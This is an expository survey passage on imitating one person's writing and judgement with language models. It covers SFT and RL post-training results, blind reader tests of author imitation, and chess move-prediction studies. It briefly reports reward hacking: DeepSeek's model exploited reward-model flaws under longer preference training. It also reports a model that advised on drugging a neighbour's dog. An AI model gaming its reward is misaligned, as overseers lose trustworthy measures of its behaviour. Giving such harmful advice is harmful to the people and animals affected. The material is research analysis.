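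Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to an SFT-only model of the same size 73% of the time, so the later training stages improved the model considerably. The demonstrations also had to match what customers asked for. OpenAI trained GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, and labellers preferred the resulting models to the SFT model less than 30% of the time. Those collections leaned towards classification and short answers, while customers mostly wanted the model to write something.

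OpenAI then checked whether InstructGPT suited only the people who had trained it. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. That is a fairly easy test, since most people would prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't. In a harder test, OpenAI split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models, each on four of the groups. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training data and 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out.

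The small difference was good news for OpenAI, which wanted a model for everyone, but it is less encouraging for someone copying one editor. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response but not the identity of the person ranking them, so it has to give a response the same score for everyone. Its accuracy of 72.4% is almost the same as the 72.6% rate at which training labellers agreed with each other. Some of their disagreement was surely carelessness, but some must have been personal taste, which this reward model could not link to individual labellers.

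### A thousand examples and no reinforcement learning

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used no RL in *LIMA*. They trained a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. The examples included 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from a collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200.

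Hundreds of people must have written the demonstrations, but the researchers tried to make the answers sound alike. They discarded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and wrote their own in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. In early trials, this consistency improved the model.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RL on human feedback. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2% to 76.1%, although the test covered only ten chats. In experiments on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved results, but using up to 16 times as many examples from the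 same source did not.

The results on refusals come closer to testing judgement. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the user only implied the intent. When asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, it recommended a medicine. It seems to have learned more about how to refuse than about when to refuse, though 13 examples are very few for learning either.

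The superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches format, has held up better for style than for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on the LIMA examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples worked far better on mathematics and multi-step questions, so a good general format does not bring out everything a model can do. Most of the ability must still have come from pretraining, because a thousand examples could hardly teach mathematics from nothing.

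*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews later work and similarly argues that much of the difference between a base model and a chat model lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but that reasoning may involve deeper changes.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from the same base model. R1-Zero was trained with RL and no SFT, and it was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

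R1's training began with a cold start on "thousands" of demonstrations. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's solutions and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek wanted reasoning in the first person because users found it more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) noted that the exact composition of the set was unknown.

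The scores below, in percent, follow R1 through its four stages.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Preference of a model judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
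| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

After the cold start alone, R1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but reasoned worse. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start set, but a simpler explanation is that R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of RL and R1 had not yet started. A few thousand rewritten solutions still raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to most of the way to R1-Zero's, so they evidently conveyed much of what R1-Zero had learned by RL. The final R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA, but the demonstrations may not be the reason, because the two models differ in every later stage as well.

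DeepSeek tested one feature of style separately, using a smaller model trained on the same cold-start data. It ran RL with and without a reward for keeping to one language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the model to one language, with about the same performance in mathematics and slightly worse performance in coding. The demonstrations had been edited to remove mixed languages, but training on them was not enough to prevent mixing during RL.

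The formula for RL with a KL penalty predicts that a habit that doesn't affect the reward will survive. But the slight loss in coding suggests that mixing languages helped a little, in which case a reward for correct answers would have favored it. The penalty may also have been too weak. In R1's first round of RL, the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured the distance from the model trained on the demonstrations.

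DeepSeek then sampled about 600,000 correct reasoning responses from that model and discarded its weights. It removed responses with mixed languages or long paragraphs, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the original base model on the resulting data before a second round of RL. The cold-start demonstrations could therefore influence the final model only through text that an intermediate model had written. Even so, R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to use "we" or avoid the first person. The style probably lasted because DeepSeek selected for readable reasoning at each stage, rather than because a few thousand examples had a permanent effect.

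DeepSeek was also cautious about RL on tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. It relied on supervised data made with human annotators and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them encouraged the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still trained specialist models with SFT and then RL, but replaced the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to them.

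### Cold starts in 2026

Most cold starts that developers described in 2026 were for agents, models that use tools over many steps. The agents' tasks included storing and retrieving memories (*MemHarness*, 2026), planning how to make a molecule (*Solvent*, 2026), finding causes in tables of data (*TRACE*, 2026), operations research (*SLAI T-Rex-V2*, 2026), crafting tools in Minecraft (*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, 2026), and searching images (*HaPRL*, 2026).

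| Report | Demonstrations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *MemHarness* | 400 per benchmark | Existing records, adapted with GPT-5.1 |
| *Solvent* | 700 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| *TRACE* | 1,200 | A teacher model's correct attempts |
| *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | 1,410 | Verified solutions |
| *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* | 4,791 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| *HaPRL* | 6,057 | An existing collection, filtered |

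Developers train general-purpose models on far more examples. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes 210,000 for general reasoning alone, plus further sets for coding, search and tool use.

Smaller demonstration sets mainly teach the model how to take part in the task. The cold start in *MemHarness* was meant to teach format rather than skill, and the model performed poorly until RL. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), SFT even lowered a four-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.9% to 48.1%, because the model had to reason in an unfamiliar format. RL then added 29.9 points.

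Some developers also tried RL without a cold start. In *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026), the video model rarely called the tool it needed, and training collapsed. *InftyThink+* (2026) also reports unstable training without a cold start. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), models trained with and without a cold start reached similar final scores, but the one without sometimes collapsed into producing garbled commands. Newer models may not need a cold start. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) used one for Qwen3-8B but trained the newer Qwen3.5-9B directly with RL.

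Verma advises getting SFT right first, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Besides SFT for form and RL with checkable rewards for judgement, Verma describes preference tuning, which teaches taste as scored by a learned judge. The book covers only RL with checkable rewards, and most of the agents above also learned from answers that software could verify. An editor's model has little trouble with form, since any current model can write a tidy paragraph, but it lacks the editor's taste. The success of 700 demonstrations in chemistry is therefore almost no guide to whether 50 or 5,000 would be enough for an editor.

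The content of the set can also matter after RL. *ASTER* (2026) compared cold-start sets on one base model and found that sets in which the demonstrator called a tool only once or twice hindered the long chains of tool use that harder problems required. *HaPRL* removed demonstrations full of stock recovery phrases and repeated sentences, because these patterns persisted after SFT and became endless loops when the model generated its own text. An editor's verbal tics in the demonstrations might be exaggerated in the same way.

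Several teams also concentrated their demonstrations where the model was weak. For *iCoder-27B* (2026), an AI agent selected coding tasks that the base model had failed in all four attempts and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had solved at least once. The LongCat team favoured varied examples containing at least one passage the model predicted poorly. Models trained on that selection scored higher on several reasoning tests than models trained on the full collection. An editor could do something similar by letting the model edit first and correcting only the paragraphs the editor would have edited differently.

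*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent and addresses the problem of an expert who knows more than the model. The developers put business records and tool results into the input and trained only on the agent's own words and actions.

### When to stop copying

Kang and colleagues found that loss on held-out demonstrations predicted well which SFT checkpoint would do best after RL, but developers have not always found it reliable. Ouyang and colleagues saw the held-out loss start to worsen after one pass through the demonstrations, yet further passes improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings, so they trained for 16 passes. Zhou and colleagues saw the same conflict and chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. In *HaPRL*, checkpoints with lower loss often got stuck in loops, so the developers tested each one on 20 held-out prompts instead. The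 *Solvent* team did choose the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

The disagreement may arise because Kang and colleagues wanted to predict accuracy in mathematics after RL, while Ouyang and Zhou cared about how well the responses read. Held-out loss measures how much probability the model gives to the expert's exact words, so as a model becomes more confident in one good wording, its loss rises wherever the expert used another. Stopping when the loss on ten spare corrections begins to rise could therefore end training before the model has learned enough of the editor's voice. Reading a few dozen sample edits from each checkpoint would be a useful second check.

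### What pooling does to one person's habits

Suppose the editor had been one of OpenAI's 40 labellers and never opened a sentence with an adverb, while the other 39 opened 20% of their sentences that way. If all 40 wrote the same amount, a model that copied their combined frequencies would open 19.5% of its sentences with an adverb, so SFT on the pooled demonstrations would preserve almost nothing of the editor's rule.

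RL on pooled rankings can remove minority tastes more actively. If 60% of labellers would keep a charming anecdote and 40%, including our editor, would cut it, a model that copies them keeps it 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to their rankings gives keeping it an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. By the formula for RL with a KL penalty, the model then keeps the anecdote 77% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99% of the time at β = 0.1, although nobody showed that the minority was wrong.

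One editor's corrections would avoid both effects, provided the reward also came from that editor. They would also have much of the consistency that Zhou and colleagues and DeepSeek had to create by filtering and rewriting. But these developers wanted models that most people would like or that gave correct answers, and none of the scores they report measures whether a model sounds like a particular person.

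## Blind reader tests of models trained on one writer

A blind reader test measures whether a model sounds like a particular person. Readers see something the person wrote next to something written by a model trained on that person's work, and they try to pick out the real one. If the imitation were perfect, they would be right half the time. In other versions, readers say which of two imitations is closer to an original, or which text is better written.

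To test a model of our editor, a developer could hold back 20 drafts from training, have the editor and the model each correct them, and ask the editor's colleagues to pick out the editor's versions. Twenty comparisons would give only a rough estimate, since a score of 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 73%. The result would also depend on the readers, because a colleague of ten years may recognize the model's version when nobody else can, while someone who has never read the editor's work can only guess which version seems more human.

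The colleagues would also need to see the original drafts, because a corrected paragraph doesn't show what was removed. Even then, the editor's version and the model's might both look like the editor's work. A model can therefore pass the test without making the same choices as the editor.

### A philosopher's answers

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote mainly about consciousness, free will and evolution. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting one answer from Dennett and four from the model for each. Readers saw all five answers and tried to pick Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well short of the 80% the researchers had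 expected. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

The experts picked Dennett's answer out of five 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If the model's four answers were equally convincing, each drew about 12% of the choices, so the experts chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as any one of them. At that ratio, they might have picked Dennett's answer about 81% of the time if it had been paired with just one model answer.

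How researchers select the model's answers can greatly change the result. Someone who generates a hundred answers and shows readers the best four is testing their own taste along with the model. Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not select answers for quality, so their result describes the model's ordinary output, including its weaker answers. An editor using such a model would probably ask for several versions and keep the best, which would be harder to tell from the writer's own work.

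The test partly measured whether the model reproduced Dennett's views as well as his style, because an expert can reject an answer that defends a position Dennett never held. Dennett thought that most of the model's answers were pretty good and that he could have endorsed a few, but that others got his views wrong. However, readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Many of them presumably knew Dennett's work too, but if fine points of his philosophy had been the main clue, the experts should have had a clearer advantage. Ordinary participants, who had to pick out a human philosopher's answer, scored close to chance.

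The questions also covered subjects that Dennett had written about for decades, such as free will and whether a robot could have beliefs. The model could state his position by drawing on passages from its training text, without having to work out what he would think about something new. Readers also couldn't ask follow-up questions to check whether it understood that position.

### Fifty authors and two kinds of imitator

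In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared models with human imitators instead of with the author. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of their style, and a detailed summary of what the new passage should contain.

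In a second condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of the 30 living authors they selected from the 50. They bought each author's books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. They then trained the copy on these pairs, with the description as the input and the excerpt as the demonstrated response. They excluded the passages that the imitators would have to recreate from the training data.

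The follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), explains why readers did not choose between a model's imitation and the author's own text. They might have recognised the original or found it online, and preferred it for that reason. When judging style, readers read the original passage for reference and chose the closer of two imitations. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* says graduate students preferred the models' imitations to the writers' own work, but the published tests show only that they preferred the models' imitations to other people's.

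The 28 writers also served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people. The table shows how often each group chose the model's text, in percent.

| Model | Experts, closer in style | Experts, better written | General readers, closer in style | General readers, better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with 20 excerpts | 29 | 27 | 51 | 57 |
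| Trained on the author's books | 74 | 58 | 80 | 70 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Their figure of 8.16 for the experts' judgements of style in the bottom row does not mean that experts chose the model eight times as often. It divides the odds of choosing the model's text by the odds of choosing the human's. With a share $p$ of choices going to the model, that gives

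$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

so 8.16 corresponds to ordinary odds of about 2.9 to 1, or 74%. The table's top row comes from converting the reported ratios in this way.

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the prompted texts came from three models imitating 50 authors and the others from one model imitating 30. But experts preferred GPT-4o's prompted texts to the human writers' in only 12% of comparisons, and training it on the author's books raised that rate about fivefold. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon calls this dependence on how people use the model the most surprising result.

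Chakrabarty and Dhillon report larger margins. Experts preferred the human's writing in 82.7% of pairs when the model was only prompted, but preferred the model's in 62.2% after it was trained. On style, they preferred the trained model in 81.1% of pairs. These figures count the majority vote of three experts on each pair, which exaggerates individual readers' preferences. If three independent readers each choose the model 74% of the time, the majority will choose it about 83% of the time. The follow-up adds 131 lay judges and some interviews, but it is not an independent replication because it used the same 28 experts, the same 50 authors and the same numbers of pairs.

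Both papers also base their results on very few texts by the trained models. Each of the 30 models produced one excerpt, which readers compared with three human versions. Readers preferred the model's style more often than not for 29 of the 30 authors, but each author's result comes from 72 judgements of a single passage. Adding readers would show more precisely how that passage was received, but not whether the model's next passage would do as well.

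A single passage also can't show how often a habit occurs. If an author makes a certain kind of joke once a chapter, one such joke in an excerpt looks right, even if the model would put one in every excerpt. Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, asks why tests of machine writing so often rely on short excerpts and on models trained to imitate particular professionals. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply in effect that an excerpt isolates voice and that the models could not yet sustain a long work. They accept that their results don't extend to long works, and that their human writers may not have been especially good mimics.

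The researchers replaced any model excerpt that left out part of the required content or copied the author's text. They then had GPT-4o fix grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the trained models' output, and they describe no similar editing of the human texts. This editing may have had little effect on the style judgments, but it could plausibly account for some of the experts' preference on quality, which was only 58%.

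### Closer in style, but not always better

The experts' judgements of style and quality had a correlation of 0.64 for prompted models and 0.39 for models trained on the author's books. The variation shared by the two judgements therefore fell from about 41% to 15%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues think experts' judgements of stylistic faithfulness and quality were linked because clichés and other marks of machine writing affected both. A prompted model's excerpt might contain mixed metaphors, purple prose and needless explanation, which made it both less like Junot Díaz's writing and worse. Training on the author's books removed most of these marks, and experts could then find a passage faithful without finding it better, or the reverse.

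Other results in the study support this account. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% (one in 30) of those from models trained on the books. Experts tended to reject the prompted excerpts that Pangram rated most machine-like, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that tendency. After training on the books, cliché density accounted for 1.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. General readers hadn't penalised machine-like text in the first place, and their correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45.

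The explanation is plausible but not proven. The prompted excerpts came from three models of differing skill, so a weak model could lose on both style and quality and raise the correlation. All the later excerpts came from versions of GPT-4o. Comparing the two correlations for GPT-4o alone, on the same 30 authors, would remove that difference.

The reasons readers gave also suggest that quality and resemblance can conflict. Lay judges usually praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is known for very long sentences. Experts paid more attention to the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax, but in interviews after the study, one admitted to looking mainly for readability and perhaps passing over the more unusual text.

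If style and quality are only weakly linked, a developer planning RL cannot count on a reward for better writing to teach the editor's style as well. Early on, when the model's output is full of clichés, the reward will also make it sound more like the editor. Once the clichés are gone, the reward may depend little on resemblance and could even penalise the editor's more eccentric habits.

Some of the improvement in style probably came from the model losing its usual voice rather than picking up the author's. But the trained models did pick up traits specific to one writer. The imitation of Díaz mixed Spanish slang with wry humour, and the imitation of Tony Tulathimutte became ribald and profane. OpenAI's post-training had made GPT-4o polite, so further SFT evidently overrode some of that training.

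### What the models had to work with

None of these models learned from a small set of demonstrations. Tulathimutte had published only two books, the fewest of any writer Chakrabarty and colleagues mention, while the model trained on Haruki Murakami used 22. If each book has 50,000 to 80,000 words, two books contain 20 to 32 times as much text as our editor's fifty paragraphs.

Within that range, models trained on more text did not imitate their authors more successfully, and the correlation between training set size and the gain over prompting was below 0.1. The data don't show whether much less text would be enough, because no author had fewer than two books. The comparison is also between different authors, some of whom may be easier to imitate than others. In addition, the researchers gave most models three passes through the author's books but used only one pass for four authors with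 a lot of text, including Murakami, which narrowed the differences in how much training the models received. A better test would train several models on increasingly large shares of one author's work.

Training also used, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the prompts contained. Nobody trained a model on only the 20 excerpts that the prompted models were given, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from changing the weights and how much from the additional text. Training on only those excerpts would be the closest condition to our editor's case.

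The writers' fame probably helped as well. GPT-4o's pretraining data probably included their books, or at least many reviews and quotations, and every training input included the writer's name. Training could therefore strengthen an existing association between the name and the style. The model would have few or no such associations with a magazine editor's name, so it would have to learn the editor's style from the corrections alone.

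The imitators did not have to decide which events to write about, because each received a summary of the author's original passage that described its events in order. For a passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, the summary specified a distracted phone call from a gym, the purchase of a television and video recorder on September 11, a honeymoon in Barbados, and the narrator's awe at a woman leaping from the North Tower. Moshfegh had already decided what to include, what to leave out and where to end. Giving the editor's model the same help would mean telling it to cut the anecdote and then checking how smoothly it did so.

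Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that the task still required creative judgement. They point to an imitation of Marilynne Robinson, whose effects depend on the arrangement of clauses and the movement between concrete images and reflection, which nobody could fully specify in a prompt. They are right that the writing was difficult, but these choices concern how to express given content, so the test provides very little evidence about whether a model would choose the same content.

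Finally, no developer trained any of these models with RL aimed at the author after training it on the author's work. The order for GPT-4o was closer to the reverse, since OpenAI had used RL to make it a helpful assistant before the researchers began SFT. Because no later training could alter what the models learned from the demonstrations, the results show how much of a writer's voice SFT can instil but not how much would survive later RL that rewarded something else.

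### Everyday writers with little text

Most people who might want a personal model are everyday writers, and studies have had much less success imitating their writing than that of famous novelists. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) covered more than 400 everyday writers and gave each model a few samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say, without training it further. The models partly captured people's styles in news and email but struggled with the informal writing in blogs and forums.

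*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a more striking failure. The researchers asked a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to write posts in the style of each of 50 bloggers. They tried four kinds of prompt, ranging from only a summary of the content to a combination of samples by the blogger, contrasting samples by other people and measurements of style. They measured resemblance with LUAR, a program that converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts by the same person get similar lists. The table compares real posts with the model's posts after it had seen five samples.

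| Text compared with the blogger's posts | Similarity (LUAR) | Rated as the same author, % |
|---|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 30 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 | 7 |
| Posts by the model, given five samples | 0.508 | 31 |

By LUAR's measure, the model's imitations were less like the blogger's writing than a stranger's posts were, whichever of the four kinds of prompt was used. On the second measure, the share of posts rated as the same author's, the model did as well as the real blogger. A developer could truthfully report either complete failure or complete success, depending on the measure. The reported comparison relies on automatic scores, and a blind test with regular readers of these blogs would help show which result is closer to the truth.

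LUAR's scores may be low partly because models have recognisable styles of their own. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that each model's writing differed from people's writing and from other models', even when it was imitating someone. An imitation could therefore contain many of a blogger's habits and still differ greatly from any human's writing because of the model's own style. Readers who know the blogger might notice the habits first and the model's style later, or not at all.

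The instructions can also make an imitation less faithful. In the same study, the more complex prompt discouraged models from reusing the author's sentences and phrases, and most models then repeated less than people normally do. People naturally repeat their favourite expressions, so a developer who penalises every repeated phrase as copying could remove some of the editor's most recognisable habits.

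Instructions can also give away too much. In the study of 50 bloggers, taking the prompt from a post's first sentence instead of from a neutral summary inflated the baseline scores by 28 percentage points, because the first sentence showed the model some of the blogger's style. The same could happen in a test of the editor's model if the developer's notes on each draft included phrases from the editor's correction.

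Scores from automatic judges can also reflect a writer's subject matter instead of style. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 115,471 sentences by Dickens, Austen, Twain, Alcott and Melville. They tested its output with a classifier instead of readers. The classifier matched real sentences to the right novelist with 87% accuracy, but those sentences differed in content as well as style, so it could learn to associate boats and whales with Melville. In their informal reading, Rezaei and colleagues counted a mention of the Mississippi as a sign of Twain's style. A classifier trained on our editor's gardening columns might similarly give a high score to any paragraph about roses.

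The two studies of prompting never changed the models' weights, so their poor results don't rule out success with training on a few examples. DITTO, a method described in a later section, attempts such training. With so few examples, a writer's consistency might matter more than fame. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* suggests that authorship verification software is easier to fool when the author writes in much the same way from one document to the next, whether or not that style is unusual. An editor who applies a few plain rules every time may be easier to copy than a more original one whose corrections depend on the piece.

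## Tests of predicting one person's unseen decisions

Readers who compare two texts can overlook the decisions behind them, such as which anecdote the writer left out. Predicting decisions tests judgement more directly. A developer trains a model on some of a person's recorded decisions, then counts how often it makes the same choice as the person on the rest. Each prediction is a chess move, a number, or a yes-or-no answer, so imitating the person's style doesn't raise the model's score.

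Suppose our editor has made 400 recorded decisions about whether to keep an opening anecdote. The developer trains a model on 300 of them, and it predicts 79 of the other 100 correctly. If a model of editors in general would get 75 right, only the four additional correct predictions reflect anything about this editor, so the test needs a general model for comparison. Running the editor's model on a colleague's decisions also helps. If it predicts those equally well, it has probably learned about anecdotes rather than about the editor.

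The studies closest to this design all stop after supervised training. They show how well a model reproduces a person's judgement on new inputs, but not whether it would still do so after RL.

### A person's own consistency as a ceiling

No model can predict a person perfectly if the person would decide differently on another day. Suppose the editor makes the more likely of two choices on each draft with probability $q$. The best a model can do is to predict that choice every time, which is right with probability $q$. If the editor decides on the same drafts again after forgetting the first round, the two rounds agree with probability $a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Solving for $q$ gives the ceiling:

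$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If an editor judges the same drafts twice and repeats 82% of the decisions, a model can predict at most 90% of them, assuming every draft is equally uncertain. If the editor is instead sure about 64% of the drafts and in effect tosses a coin on the rest, the two rounds still agree 82% of the time, but no model can score above 82%. The true ceiling lies between these two figures, so a model that scores 80% may have almost nothing left to learn about this editor.

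Few studies ask anyone to decide twice. Without that, a low score could mean a poor model or an erratic person.

### Chess players with thousands of games

Chess suits this kind of test because websites record every move, and some amateurs have played tens of thousands of games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used fast games from the site Lichess. The researchers started with Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a typical human would make and has nine versions for players of different ratings. They trained one version further on 80% of a single player's games, then tested it on games they had held back. Later work calls the resulting model Maia-Individual.

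The table shows the percentage of the player's moves that each model predicted correctly. The general model is the version of Maia closest to the player's rating.

| Games by the player | General model | Personal model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0 | 56.7 | +4.7 |
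| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 | +5.2 |

With 1,000 games, personal training made the predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model fitted chance features of the training games. Their training settings, which they chose using players with at least 10,000 games, may have contributed. With the final settings, the model processed about 7.5 million positions during training. At about 40 positions a game, that is about 230 passes through the training games of someone who has played 1,000, but only six for someone who has played 40,000. The result in the first row may therefore reflect settings that suit large sets rather than a lack of information in 1,000 games.

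Memorised openings didn't explain the improvement with more games. The researchers left the first ten half-moves (five by each player) out of the scores, and by the thirtieth half-move only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the player's training games. The personal models kept their advantage throughout the game. They also predicted decisions in games from the month after the training period about as well as those in a random sample of earlier games.

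The gain of four or five percentage points took a lot of data, but it was specific to the player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the personal models of 400 players on games by each of those players, and guessed that each set of games was by the player whose model predicted its moves most accurately. With 100 games, leaving out the openings, the guess was right about 95% of the time, compared with 0.25% by chance. With ten games, it was right 47% of the time.

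Even such a small advantage can identify someone if there are enough games. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of moves correctly and each wrong one 50%. Over 100 games, or about 4,000 moves, the right model gets about 2,200 correct and each wrong one about 2,000, while chance typically shifts each count by only about 32. Over ten games, the counts are about 220 and 200, and chance typically shifts each by about 10, so one of the 399 wrong models will often score highest.

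Mistakes were at least as distinctive as good moves. When the researchers used only blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, identification accuracy from 100 games rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9% with openings included. This suggests that an editor's questionable corrections may reveal more about that editor than corrections any editor would make. A developer who removes the questionable ones to clean up the training set could also remove some of the editor's judgement.

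Preliminary attempts to model grandmasters improved accuracy less than modeling weaker players did, perhaps because grandmasters so often play the best move, which ordinary chess programs already predict. Editing has no agreed best choice, so expert editors may differ from one another more than grandmasters do.

Detecting a small advantage also takes many test cases. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of drafts, reliably detecting a four-point gain for the personal model over the general one would take about 1,000 held-out decisions, so ten corrections held out from a set of 50 would be far too few.

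### Learning a new player from twenty games

Predicting one chess player's moves had required 5,000 of their games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced this to 20 with a method called Maia4All, which first learns about other players. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours.

Tang and colleagues started from Maia-2, a general chess model that represents each of 11 rating levels by an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that adjusts the network's predictions. They gave each of 1,100 very active players, 100 per level, a separate embedding, then trained these embeddings and the rest of the network on up to 100,000 positions per player, or about 2,500 games. They also trained a second network to recognise which of the 1,100 players had made a given set of moves.

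When a new player arrives, the second network finds the known players whose moves look most similar. The new player's embedding starts as a weighted average of theirs. Training on the new player's moves then adjusts only the 128 numbers in that embedding.

The table gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly for 110 players who were not among the 1,100.

| Model | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
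|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model (Maia-2) | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| General model, trained directly on the player | 51.9 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| Maia4All, starting from similar players | 53.2 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.7 |

Twenty games produced a gain of 1.7 points, close to what Maia-Individual achieved with 5,000. Using 500 games added less than half a point. This suggests that a few games are enough to show which known players someone resembles, and that most of the useful detail comes from those players' records. It is less clear how much of the gain is specific to the player. Another baseline that started every newcomer from the average of the known players at the same rating would help separate what the model learned about this player from what it learned about active players in general.

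Tang and colleagues describe the method as 250 times more data-efficient, but that figure counts only the new player's games. The known players supplied up to 2.75 million more games. These players also had to cover the range of skill, since accuracy fell when the researchers drew them only from the low, middle or high ratings. A publisher with corrections by hundreds of editors could try something similar for a new editor, but a freelance editor with fifty paragraphs and no colleagues' records could not.

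Training fewer parameters also helped when data were scarce. With 20 games, adjusting the whole network gave 53.0%, slightly worse than adjusting the embedding alone. With 500 games, adjusting the whole network was slightly better, at 54.0% against 53.7% for the embedding alone. This supports using a small adapter for fifty corrections, though the differences are slight.

Tang and colleagues note that amateurs don't always make the same move in the same position, so the highest possible prediction accuracy is far below 100%, but they don't estimate it. A gain of 1.7 points would be impressive if that maximum were 56% and modest if it were 80%.

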